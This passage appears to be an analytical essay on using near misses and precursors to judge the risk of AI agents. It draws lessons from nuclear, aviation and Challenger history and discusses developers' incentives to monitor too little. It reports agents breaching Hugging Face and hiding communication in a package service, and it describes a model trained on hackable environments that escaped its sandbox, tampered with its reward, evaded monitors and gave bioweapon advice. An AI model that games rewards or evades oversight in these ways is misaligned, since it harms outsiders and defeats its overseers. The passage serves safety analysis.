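The NRC now shares such lessons much more deliberately. After the Duane Arnold storm, it held a public webinar for the industry and sent out an information notice with the results of the analysis.

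### How good were the predictions?

The programme's first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982), screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. It examined 529 in detail and found 169 precursors, 52 of them significant. From the scores, it estimated that severe core damage would occur between 1.7 and 4.5 times per 1,000 years of reactor operation. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of that estimate. According to the preface, the estimate might be too low by a factor of two or three, or too high by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

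Sattison's central estimate is 2.3 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors, about the size the American fleet reached in the 1980s, would have a severe accident roughly every four years. But Reyes's list, which runs to 2005, contains no second case of core damage. The same method applied to events from 1980 and 1981 gave 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years, or about one accident every 60 years in a fleet of that size, which fits the record much better.

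The first estimate may have been too high, or it may have been about right for the 1970s and the reforms after Three Mile Island removed most of the danger. Sattison attributes the lower estimate to more reliable systems and additional protection. The accident record alone cannot show which explanation is right, because a false warning and one that people acted on in time both end without an accident.

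The evidence is firmer that precursors reveal dangers analysts have missed. Reyes reports that about 26% of the precursors between 1993 and 2004 involved a starting event or type of failure that the plant's own risk study had not explicitly modelled. One was at Davis-Besse again, where inspectors found in 2002 that the lid of the reactor vessel had deteriorated. Together with other faults at the plant, this scored 6 in 1,000. These were mature plants with detailed risk studies. AI developers have far less complete models of how their agents can fail, so they should expect a larger share of their precursors to involve failures they had not modelled.

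### Why the number of precursors is a poor guide

Many safety programmes rely on the simpler idea that small events predict large ones in a fixed proportion. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every accident that causes a major injury, there are 29 that cause minor injuries and 300 that cause none. If these proportions always held, reducing the number of accidents without injuries would also reduce the number with major injuries.

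Critics of the ratio object that minor and major accidents often have different causes. A factory can prevent most cuts and falls without making an explosion any less likely, and BP's injury rates were improving before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. The same could easily happen with AI agents. Suppose a developer's logs contain 300 refused connections, of which 290 come from a faulty software update and ten from agents looking for a way out of their restricted environment. Fixing the update would reduce the count by 97%, but the agents would be just as likely to escape.

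Nuclear data support the critics. Sattison's figures work out at about 15 precursors a year from 1969 to 1979 and 29 a year in 1980 and 1981. The fleet was growing, which explains some of the increase, but the estimated rate of core damage fell by more than 90%. Hunter's annual report also suggests that the number of precursors is a poor guide to risk. Two of the 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024 accounted for about 65% of the total risk, so giving all 74 equal attention would have put 97% of the effort into events that made up about a third of the risk.

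The number of precursors found also changes when people look harder. Reyes found a significant increase in the least serious class of precursors between 1993 and 2004, but attributed 20 of these precursors to better models and a broader selection of events for analysis. Sattison thinks the programme's methods have changed too much over the years for anyone to infer overall risk trends from its reports.

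Commercial aviation offers a more direct test, because airlines can be compared with each other. Barnett and Wang (2000) compared airlines' records of non-fatal incidents with their passengers' risk of death. Safety researchers often cite the paper for an inverse relationship, in which airlines with more recorded incidents tended to have a lower death risk. On its face, this is evidence against ranking companies by their precursors.

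This finding has at least two explanations. Heinrich's critics would say that the incidents and the fatal crashes had different causes. Or safer airlines may have recorded more of what went wrong, in which case the precursors themselves may be informative even though the totals are not. Fatal crashes are also so rare that one or two can determine an airline's death risk for a decade, so comparing a small number of airlines gives only weak evidence either way.

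None of this counts strongly against the NRC's method, which ignores events that could not lead to core damage and weights the others by how close they came to it. Reyes cautions that even these scores are rough, and that events within a factor of about three of each other are hard to tell apart. But the significant events are at least 1,000 times more serious than the least serious precursors, so a rough score is enough to rank the right ones highest. An AI developer could begin with a much cruder measure, such as recording how many safeguards an agent got past and how many remained.

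### Reward hacking as a precursor

AI developers have no comparable history of scored events, but unlike a nuclear regulator, they can deliberately create a suspected precursor and see what follows. Anthropic did this with reward hacking in 2026. It suspected that flaws in its training environments (the tasks and automatic graders a model learns from) had contributed to that year's break-ins.

Anthropic took a model in the same class as its large Opus models and trained it on 80 real environments where it could cheat. Some had already led to reward hacking in at least one earlier training run, and reviewers had found the weakness in others during a quality check. Anthropic then tested the model in simulations that drew on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and on an incident in the UK AI Security Institute's testing of Claude. A second language model generated the results of every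 command, so the trained model could not affect a real computer.

The model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated systems, including some belonging to outsiders. It would also tamper with its own reward, and it repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task. In another test, it gave advice on making biological weapons in order to satisfy a grader. Anthropic also ran the cybersecurity simulations on an earlier version of the model, from before the extra training, and on several of Anthropic's public models, and none of them behaved as badly.

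The before-and-after comparison is better evidence than a correlation. If Anthropic had only observed that models which cheat in training also attack other computers, a third factor, such as greater capability, might have explained both. Here the model behaved worse after training on flawed environments than it had before. That is good evidence that heavy reward hacking can be a step towards a serious accident, as a precursor must be. Giving a copy of the model the same amount of extra training on sound environments would make the comparison cleaner, by showing how much of the change came from the cheating and how much from additional practice at pursuing a score.

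A small amount of reward hacking is harder to interpret. All 80 environments in the experiment were vulnerable by design, whereas ordinary training mixes flawed environments with sound ones. When Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in the spring of 2026, it flagged over 10% of them, for problems that included broken tasks and configuration errors as well as reward hacking. The experiment does not establish what share of flawed environments is dangerous, or when a company should stop a training run. Anthropic found that training designed to encourage good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so the same share of flawed environments might do more damage to one model than to another.

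The experiment also doesn't give a probability of a real accident. The simulations measured what the model would attempt, but a real attack also depends on the network, the monitoring and the people on duty. The model may have behaved differently because the systems were simulated, which could make the results look either worse or better than reality. Staff based some of the simulations on incidents that had already happened, so a model that performs well in them could still fail in a way nobody has seen.

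A low level of reward hacking is encouraging, but it does not establish that a model is safe. Anthropic's public models did much better than the deliberately corrupted one, and Anthropic credits much of this to its work on reducing reward hacking. Yet Claude models had broken into real systems earlier in the year. Anthropic hypothesizes that the remaining flaws in training were partly responsible, but it does not believe that cheating in training was the only cause.

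The result also undermines the simple two-safeguard calculation, because the same bad training could make an agent more likely to attack the first safeguard and better at defeating the second. If it tripled both failure rates, accidents would become nine times as common, rising from 0.00008 to 0.00072 per run. A developer that counted only breaches of the first safeguard would see those triple and estimate 0.00024. To detect the increase in the second failure rate, it would have to retest the second safeguard with each newly trained model.

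## Why does it pay a developer to monitor too little?

A developer pays for all of its own monitoring, but much of the harm from an accident falls on others, such as the company whose servers its agents break into. So monitoring too little can be the most profitable choice, even for a developer that knows its risks exactly.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a developer spends m million dollars a year on monitoring, including the cost of acting on the findings. The chance of a serious accident that year is p₀·e^(−km), where p₀ is the chance with no monitoring and k measures how effectively each extra million lowers it. If an accident does H million dollars of total harm and the developer bears a share s of it, the developer's expected cost for the year is m + s·H·p₀·e^(−km).

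The developer gains by spending another million on monitoring as long as that cuts its expected loss by more than a million. It therefore stops at m = ln(k·p₀·s·H)/k, or spends nothing if that figure is negative. Society bears all of the harm, so the best amount for society is given by the same formula with s set to 1.

For illustration, let p₀ be 10% and H be $2 billion. Let k be 0.05, so each million dollars removes about 5% of the remaining risk.

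| Share of harm the developer bears | Spending | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (best for society) | $46 million | 1% | $20 million | $66 million |
| 20% | $14 million | 5% | $100 million | $114 million |
| 10% | Nothing | 10% | $200 million | $200 million |

A developer that bears 20% of the harm could prevent $80 million of expected harm by raising its monitoring spending from $14 million to $46 million. But the extra monitoring would cost the developer $32 million and save it only $16 million.

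The gap between what the developer spends and what would be best for society stays the same when the potential accident is worse. If H tripled, both amounts would rise by $22 million and the gap would still be $32 million. A fixed limit on what the developer can lose makes the gap wider. Every company has such a limit, because it cannot pay out more than it has. With a limit of $400 million, the developer spends $14 million whether the accident would do $2 billion of harm or $20 billion, while the best amount for society rises from $46 million to $92 million.

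Some limits on liability are deliberate. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability for radiation damage at the maximum insurance available to it. The paper suggests offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices. In the model, this exchange would help only if the certificate required much more monitoring than the developer would otherwise choose.

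### What nobody knows about the inputs

All four inputs are uncertain for AI. Precursor records can help estimate p₀, but only if the developer also tests its remaining safeguards. Estimating k would require comparing accident rates under more and less monitoring, and serious accidents are too rare for that. H could range from the cost of a cleanup to a catastrophe. The developer's share depends on courts that have decided few relevant cases and on laws that may never pass. The European Union, for example, abandoned its proposed AI Liability Directive in early 2025.

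The gap between what a developer spends on monitoring and what would be best for society depends on k. If monitoring tools are weak and k is only 0.02, the best spending level for society is $69 million, but a developer bearing 20% of the harm would spend nothing. If k is 0.2, the best level for society is $18 million and the same developer would spend $10 million. Better tools can therefore bring a selfish developer's spending closer to the best level for society without any change in the law.

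A developer may also spend too little because it underestimates the risk. One that bears all of the harm but believes p₀ is 2% will spend the same $14 million as one that knows p₀ is 10% and bears a fifth of the harm. An outsider who sees only the spending cannot tell which developer needs better information and which needs a stronger incentive. The underestimate can also persist, because a developer that barely monitors is unlikely to find the precursors that would correct it.

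OpenAI's explanation of its monitoring gaps is mostly about misjudged risk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its leading models and on their main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach had no such monitoring. The employees who had emailed executives about monitoring pointed to the release schedule instead, and both explanations could be true.

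### Work that nobody measures

Even a company willing to spend the full $46 million would depend on its employees to read the logs and make the repairs. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed how ordinary rewards can draw people away from such work. In their opening example, critics argue that teachers paid by their students' test scores will neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests do not measure.

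In the model, a worker divides attention between a task that the employer can measure and one that it cannot. The worker finds effort on either task equally burdensome, so even a tiny bonus for the measured task is reason enough to drop the other. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. This result assumes that people will do some work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks.

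In less extreme cases, some bonus is still worthwhile. If the employer can measure one task exactly, the best bonus equals the value of an extra hour on that task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. Suppose an engineer's extra hour on a product launch is worth $300, an hour reviewing logs is worth $500, and each extra hour on the launch displaces half an hour of review. The best bonus is then $300 − 0.5 × $500, or $50 an hour. A manager who overlooks the lost review might offer the full $300.

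Holmstrom and Milgrom's analysis suggests that an employer can put the measurable tasks in one job and the others in a second job with weaker bonuses. For an AI developer, that could mean a review team whose pay does not depend on the launch date. But the review team may still need the launch engineers to make a repair, which takes time from the work those engineers are rewarded for.

The other remedy is to restrict what people may do rather than reward good behavior. Since the breach, OpenAI has required monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. An engineer under deadline pressure can no longer treat monitoring as optional, although someone still has to respond to the alerts.

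Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research showing that when individual sales were hard to measure, electronics companies tended to employ their own sales staff rather than use independent sellers on commission. This fits the theory but does not test it on safety work. At an AI developer, the size of the effect would depend on how closely pay and promotion are tied to launches and benchmark scores.

### How firefighting crowds out prevention

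Companies neglect prevention even when they would keep all of the benefit. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, drew on more than a dozen case studies in industries such as semiconductors, chemicals and cars. They cite evidence that companies seriously committed to total quality management, a set of methods for finding and removing the causes of defects, outperform their competitors. Yet one study found that fewer than 10% of the 1,000 largest American companies had well-developed programmes. If firms pass up improvements that would make them money, making AI developers pay for more of the harm they cause may not be enough to get them to monitor adequately.

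Repenning and Sterman explain this neglect with feedback loops. A team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour. Capability grows as people find and fix the causes of problems, and decays when they stop.

Suppose an AI developer's managers want more evaluations than the team can run. The team can work harder, which raises output immediately but only while the extra hours last. It can also work smarter, for example by repairing test environments that keep causing failed runs, which makes every later hour more productive. Improvements to simple processes can take months to show results, and those to complex ones such as product development can take several years, so a manager with a deadline this week will usually ask for more hours.

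Once people can't work any more hours, they take time from prevention by skipping log reviews, postponing repairs and no longer writing documentation. Output rises because capability does not fall immediately. Repenning and Sterman call this delay a "grace period". When capability does fall, the team misses its targets again and managers add pressure, leaving even less time for prevention.

Cutting prevention is tempting because it can raise total output for months. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week, spends 20 of them on prevention and produces 80 units. If it stops all prevention, it produces 100 units in the first week and 2% less each week after that. Weekly output stays above 80 units for about 12 weeks, and for about 24 weeks total output stays above what the team would have produced with prevention. A manager who changed jobs in the fifth month would leave with an excellent record,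 even though weekly output would fall to about 62 units by week 24.

The loop can also run in the other direction. A team that fixes recurring faults saves time, which it can use to fix more of them. Repenning and Sterman found that leaders of successful programmes often reserved the time saved for further improvement. In most of the organisations they studied, however, cost and schedule pressure prevailed.

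A neglected machine eventually produces less, but neglected monitoring is harder to notice. If 100 developers in the earlier model each raised their spending from $14 million to $46 million, about four would avoid an accident over the year, one would have an accident anyway, and 95 would have had none in either case. Nobody can identify the four, so the staff responsible get no credit, whereas everyone can see who got a broken service running again.

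OpenAI's repairs in early July partly fit this pattern. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) notes that rebuilding the package service incidentally cleared the agents' message board. This removed a visible symptom without making the agents any less inclined to communicate. Staff also closed the routes they knew about, but they restarted the evaluations without addressing that inclination.

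OpenAI did make time for prevention in August, but only after a breach. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment work. Few of the managers in Repenning and Sterman's cases found that much time for prevention.

These case studies concern productivity rather than accidents, and the model began with two improvement programmes at a single carmaker. Repenning and Sterman report seeing the same dynamics in almost every organisation they studied. The pattern is therefore plausible at an AI developer, but this evidence doesn't show how strong it is there.

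### When ignorance looks cheaper

A record of a precursor can become evidence against the company that wrote it. After an accident, lawyers can demand the company's logs and emails, and a message showing that staff knew of the danger may hurt the company more than no message would. Knowing about a danger can also create a duty to warn people, make a repair or file a report. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned that reporting AI incidents to a national database could expose companies to litigation.

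The spending model can show when this fear would change a developer's behaviour. Suppose a developer that keeps no logs bears only 10% of any harm, because victims struggle to prove what happened, while keeping logs would raise its share to 20%. Its expected cost is $20 million if it keeps no logs and does no monitoring. If it keeps logs and spends $14 million on monitoring, it halves the chance of an accident, but its expected cost rises to $34 million. Avoiding logs and monitoring therefore saves the developer $14 million, even though it raises the expected cost to society as a whole by $86 million.

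Organisations have avoided unwelcome knowledge before. Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japan's system for governing nuclear power before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Safety problems persisted even though operators followed formal procedures.

But records can also prove that a developer took reasonable care. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, argued in the same Bloomberg Government article that companies in litigation must show they acted reasonably. A company that has studied reported incidents and made improvements has documents to prove it. If good records cut the developer's share from 20% to 10%, monitoring costs it $24 million in the model, including expected losses, which is $16 million less than the $40 million cost of doing nothing.

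Ignorance may not be much of a defence in any case. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a court held that operating a tugboat without a working radio receiver breached the duty of care, even though tugboats commonly went without one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost. A court could reason similarly about a developer that had no monitoring, even if its rivals had none either. But victims would have to show that monitoring would probably have prevented the accident, and missing logs would make that harder.

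Kierans and colleagues also draw on Decker and Rauhut, whose research with judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear field indicated that thorough records of good governance can significantly reduce liability. This evidence is useful because it comes from people who make such decisions, but AI developers lack the decades of settled rules that nuclear operators have.

Whether records help or hurt a developer legally probably depends most on what it does next. A log entry is evidence of care if the developer then fixes the problem, but evidence that it knew and did nothing if it postpones the repair. A developer whose engineers are too busy to fix what they find therefore has the strongest legal reason not to look. Giving those engineers time for repairs would lower both its legal risk and its accident risk. Safe harbours, which shield those who report early from some penalties, address the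 same legal risk from outside the company.

The wording of reporting rules also affects how much developers monitor. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* that broad or ambiguous duties can discourage companies from taking part or produce a flood of poor reports. A developer that cannot tell which events count may decide it is safest to record little.

### The cost of monitoring and the pressure of competition

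OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing used to run models) that it covers, though the overhead varies substantially between types of work. With a fixed supply of chips, a 20% overhead means about a sixth less monitored work, since 1/1.2 is about 0.83. The overhead could be a much smaller share of OpenAI's total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how much of that total the system covers.

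The system works in stages to limit the cost. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers in place by October before a human response. The cost therefore depends partly on how readily each stage passes cases on. A company could save money by making its detectors less sensitive and still truthfully claim to monitor everything.

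Monitoring can delay research as well as add computing costs. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, so even a false alarm can interrupt work. Its wider security changes caused what the company called "great cost and delays", and in August many tasks involving its upcoming Astra model were still on hold.

Delay costs a developer more when a rival can use the time. Suppose each dollar of monitoring also costs the developer 50 cents in sales that go to a competitor. In the spending model, a developer that bears 20% of the harm cuts its monitoring from $14 million to about $6 million. If it loses a full dollar in sales for each dollar of monitoring, it stops monitoring altogether. The best amount for society stays at about $46 million, because a sale that moves from one company to another is not mainly a loss to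 society. If competitors agreed to monitor equally, none would gain sales from the others' caution, but each would still choose only $14 million because the agreement would not make them pay for harm to outsiders.

The events of August 2026 give mixed evidence about how strong this pressure is. OpenAI slowed down even though Anthropic had said a few days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI also absorbed the cost of monitoring its internal research instead of charging customers, according to The Next Web, although it did not expect to make a profit until at least 2030. It later extended monitoring to all outside use of Astra involving tools, which it says uses significant compute.

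Competition therefore did not prevent a costly change. But the change followed a public breach and early evidence that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and it may not last. According to The Next Web, Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought the effort looked genuine but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. Anthropic's decision not to pause is also hard to interpret, since it could reflect either better safeguards or more commercial pressure.

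### Reputation, customers, insurers and investors

A public accident can harm a developer far beyond the compensation it pays to victims. After the Hugging Face breach, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported pressure from others in the industry, and OpenAI promised to publish a technical report. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The breach also delayed OpenAI's own research. For a breach of this size, a developer may bear much more than 20% of the total harm.

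But this pressure came in July, and the precursors had appeared in May and June, when nobody outside the company knew about them. Developers have a reputational reason to prevent accidents that will become public, but they can also hurt their reputations by looking for problems and disclosing them. A developer that searches its logs and reports four break-ins publicly may look worse than a rival that never searched.

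AI developers also partly share a reputation. Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible one. A careful developer then loses part of the reward for its care because it takes some of the blame that a careless one escapes. Published accident rates for each developer would help, if developers counted accidents the same way.

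Customers have most influence over the products they use. Consistent with this, OpenAI had not extended all of the protections in its public products to its internal evaluations before the breach. In later tests, the instructions and software that surround the model in ChatGPT could make it more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym evaluations. The need to test the model without safeguards does not explain the lack of a monitor that only observes, and no customer could have noticed that it was missing.

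Insurers could make developers pay for risk before an accident by charging less to those that monitor well. According to Kierans and colleagues, insurers and credit rating agencies increasingly judge nuclear operators on wider governance rather than minimum compliance, and a good record can improve access to insurance and financing. But an insurer that cannot observe monitoring would have to charge careful and careless developers the same. Insurance might then weaken the incentive to monitor, because the developer would pay for the monitoring while the insurer paid for the accident. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a similar problem with home insurance, which leaves owners with too little reason to prevent fires, and cite an argument for subsidising fire extinguishers.

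Investors would also need to see the monitoring to reward it. Gailmard and colleagues found that companies' disclosures of AI risks to American securities regulators tend to be general and lack technical detail. OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock market listings in August 2026. A listing gives more shareholders a reason to worry about accidents, but it also gives them regular figures for revenue and growth. Unless a company also publishes its monitoring coverage and how quickly it resolves serious alerts, shareholders will see a cut in monitoring as a saving.

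## Why do people who see a near miss carry on as before?

Even a developer that pays the full cost of its accidents depends on staff to treat a near miss as a warning. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University have found that people often count a lucky escape as a success instead.

### The experiments

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Each participant read that the manager's decisions had led to one of three outcomes: a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly after a near miss and a success, but significantly differently after a failure. An organisation that judges managers this way gives those who avoid failure by luck little reason to change how they make decisions.

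Dillon and Tinsley's online supplement describes further experiments on whether near misses also affect what people choose to do. In one, two groups saw the same failure data, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. In another, students chose a vehicle's operations day by day, could look up estimates of wheel damage, and earned money based on their results. Across these studies, people with near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option.

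Dillon and Tinsley explain this by distinguishing the risk people feel from the probability they would calculate. Participants who knew of a near miss felt safer but did not necessarily think failure was less probable. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that the feeling comes from association with the earlier event, which ended well, while people calculate the probability by applying rules. If so, a manager could quote the correct accident probability and still feel comfortable ignoring it.

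*Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the riskier choices people make after a near miss to base-rate neglect, or giving too little weight to how often such situations generally end badly. Construal level theory predicts that concrete thinking makes this neglect worse, because it draws attention to the details of one case. An engineer reading the log of a single run that ended harmlessly is thinking concretely.

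Expertise doesn't seem to do much to prevent complacency after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes research on floods and hurricanes in which both risk professionals and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. The evidence from real evacuations is less clear. An article on PreventionWeb describes an earlier study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina after people there had evacuated. The researchers found that this false alarm played only a minor role in decisions about whether to leave before the next hurricane, Fran.

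### Luck or resilience

People can describe the same near miss in ways that suggest either a resilient system or a vulnerable one. In the invented case of the agent looking for a sales file, a manager could report that an engineer caught the agent in time, or that someone happened to look at the screen when nobody was due to.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people underestimate later danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counters the effect, but the benefit may be small. According to risk communication specialist Sandman (2014), the research shows that people who hear a near miss described this way are about as likely to take precautions as people who hear of no near miss. A report that stresses how well the safeguards worked could therefore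 leave staff less careful than if they had never read it.

Sandman makes an exception for vivid, frightening events such as Three Mile Island. Even there, although the public saw a serious accident, industry spokespeople took the small release of radiation as evidence that nuclear power was safe.

Some near misses involve both luck and resilience. *Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) describes the 2016 theft from Bangladesh's central bank, in which thieves sent fraudulent payment instructions. A Deutsche Bank employee noticed that one instruction misspelled "foundation" and asked about it, preventing at least $850 million in further losses. The employee was alert, but the thieves could easily have spelled the word correctly.

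Investors also seem to see near misses as a sign of resilience. Van Steen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Schuetz and colleagues in which investors valued companies more highly after a near miss with ransomware than when there had been no attack. This could be reasonable if the attack revealed a strong defence, but investors might also place a higher value on a company that was merely lucky.

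### Which near misses airlines learned from

Airlines offer a test outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analysed American carriers' safety records from 1990 to 2007. It compared each airline with itself over time, so lasting differences between airlines could not explain the results. Airlines improved after their own and other airlines' accidents. They also improved after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after those without clear warnings of significant danger.

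According to a university press release on Newswise, the 64 airlines in the study paid attention to fires on board and ice on the wings, which had caused accidents before. They did not look closely at events such as an aircraft rolling on the runway when it should have been stationary. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* reports that airlines learned from a near miss only if it fit a recognised category and people knew that this category had caused accidents.

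The result may mean that types of event that have never caused an accident are less dangerous, so airlines had less to learn from them. The lack of improvement also does not show how many accidents more attention would have prevented. But the two conditions are worrying for AI developers, because few types of agent behaviour have a history of accidents. For example, when OpenAI's agents turned a package service into a message board, the event fitted no familiar category.

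Even good data can leave the meaning of a near miss open. Madsen and colleagues cite one month of surveillance at four American airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway but some came within three seconds of a possible collision:

| Airport | Close calls | Aircraft interactions | Close calls per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 21 | 253,360 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 8 | 148,883 | 5 |
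| Minneapolis-St. Paul | 6 | 64,607 | 9 |
| Memphis | 5 | 16,433 | 30 |

Atlanta had the most close calls and Memphis the highest rate, though that rate is based on only five events. Madsen and colleagues ask whether Atlanta's number means that a collision is more likely there or that its staff are better at handling aircraft close together. Readers can't tell from the table; an investigator would have to find out what kept the aircraft apart each time.

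### Challenger and the widening of what is acceptable

A single near miss can reassure people, and a series of them can change an organisation's standards. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this shift in standards "normalization of deviance" in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and under the original design hot gas was not supposed to damage them at all.

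Engineers found damage to an O-ring after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. According to Vaughan, they acknowledged the problem, studied it and concluded that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint, with the second ring as a backup. NASA then formally accepted the risk and flew again. When later flights came back with O-ring damage, the engineers compared it with what earlier flights had survived. They came to expect damage they would once have counted as a design failure, and looked for new explanations only when the damage was worse. Each step followed the rules, which is why Vaughan rejected the idea that managers had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

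The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected to the engineers' claim that a ring burned a third of the way through had a safety factor of three. The designers had intended no burning at all, so the damage showed that nobody fully understood the joint or could be sure that the burning would go no deeper on the next flight.

The main problem with Vaughan's account is that some people had not accepted the risk. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA about the cold and urged it to wait. According to Motherboard, Larry Mulloy, a NASA manager, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch — next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. One of those engineers, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in writing the previous summer that a failed joint could kill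 the crew. This suggests that schedule pressure and the power to overrule dissent mattered too, along with a gradual change in standards.

Both explanations can be true. Years of accepted damage had made it harder for the engineers to argue that this launch was different, and they had to make the case in one evening with incomplete data. Tinsley likewise writes of near misses in general that dysfunctional leadership is sometimes to blame, but that more basic psychology also contributes. Replacing a reckless manager would therefore solve only part of the problem.

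Hindsight is another reason for caution, because organisations accept many departures from a design without any accident, and people rarely write about those. Sandman suggests asking whether a tank that exploded had more near misses beforehand than the tanks that did not. For Challenger, this kind of comparison does reveal a warning. Before the launch, NASA and Thiokol looked only at the flights with O-ring damage and saw no clear link with temperature. The commission included the undamaged flights as well, and found heat damage or soot on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and on every colder launch. Challenger took off at 36°F, 15 degrees colder than any earlier launch.

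### When it is rational to feel safer

Surviving a risk is some evidence that the risk is small, so feeling safer is not always a mistake. Sandman argues that whether it is a mistake depends on what people already know. A safety professional who knows how often a certain mistake leads to an accident learns from one harmless outcome only that the mistake is still happening. Someone who doesn't know the rate can reasonably take each harmless outcome as a sign that it is low. Sandman offers this as a hypothesis about why the two groups disagree, and knew of no study that had tested it.

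Suppose a developer thinks its last safeguard is equally likely to be strong, failing 1 time in 1,000, or weak, failing 1 time in 10. The chance that it fails against the next agent to reach it is the average of the two, about 5.1%. Then an agent reaches the safeguard, and it holds. A strong safeguard would hold 99.9% of the time and a weak one 90% of the time, so by Bayes' rule the probability that it is weak becomes 0.9/(0.9 + 0.999), or 47%. The chance of failure next time falls only to 4.8%. After 20 successes in a row it is 1.2%, and after 40 it is 0.25%.

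The developer is right to become more confident, but one success should hardly change its behaviour. In the earlier example, a $100,000 pause that would prevent a $20 million breach was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.5%. The safeguard would have to hold 31 times in a row for the estimated risk to fall below that.

A near miss is also evidence about the first safeguard, which failed. Suppose the developer had thought it 90% likely that agents get past this safeguard in 1 run in 10,000, and 10% likely that they do so in 1 run in 100. In the first 100 runs, one agent gets past it and the last safeguard holds. The probability of the higher rate rises from 10% to 81%. Together, the updates about both safeguards raise the estimated chance of an accident about sevenfold, from about 1 in 18,000 runs to about 1 in 2,600, even though nobody was harmed. A team that considers only the outcome notices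 the weak evidence that the last safeguard works and misses the stronger evidence that the first one fails more often than expected.

If the developer already knew from long experience how often agents get past the first safeguard, another such event would not change its estimate of that rate. The developer would learn only that the last safeguard had worked, and would be right to think its system slightly safer.

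People who update this way also assume that conditions will stay the same. O-rings that had survived warmer launches were poor evidence about a launch at 36°F, and a safeguard that has held against one model may fail against a more capable one. The crew of Southwest Flight 1455 made a similar mistake at Burbank, California, in March 2000. They flew a steep, fast approach of a kind that had worked before, but the runway was relatively short for a Boeing 737. The aircraft went through a blast fence, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Investigators concluded that a longer runway would probably have prevented the accident.

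Dillon and Tinsley considered whether Bayesian updating could explain their results. It probably cannot explain all of them, because participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of harm. The airline data and Vaughan's history are harder to judge, because nobody recorded what people believed before each event.

### What carries over to software teams

The evidence for software teams is thin, and one experiment found a contrary effect. In *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) varied whether participants had a previous near miss and whether the options appeared as gains or losses. When the options appeared as gains, a near miss made people significantly more likely to choose the safer response. The effect of a near miss on a security decision may therefore depend on whether the choice is framed in terms of gains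 or losses.

Field data could help settle the matter, but little exists. Van Steen and colleagues write that cybersecurity has no shared definition of a near miss and that most of its datasets cover successful attacks or the characteristics of malicious software. They also ask how researchers could tell a safeguard's routine work from a near miss that reveals a new weakness.

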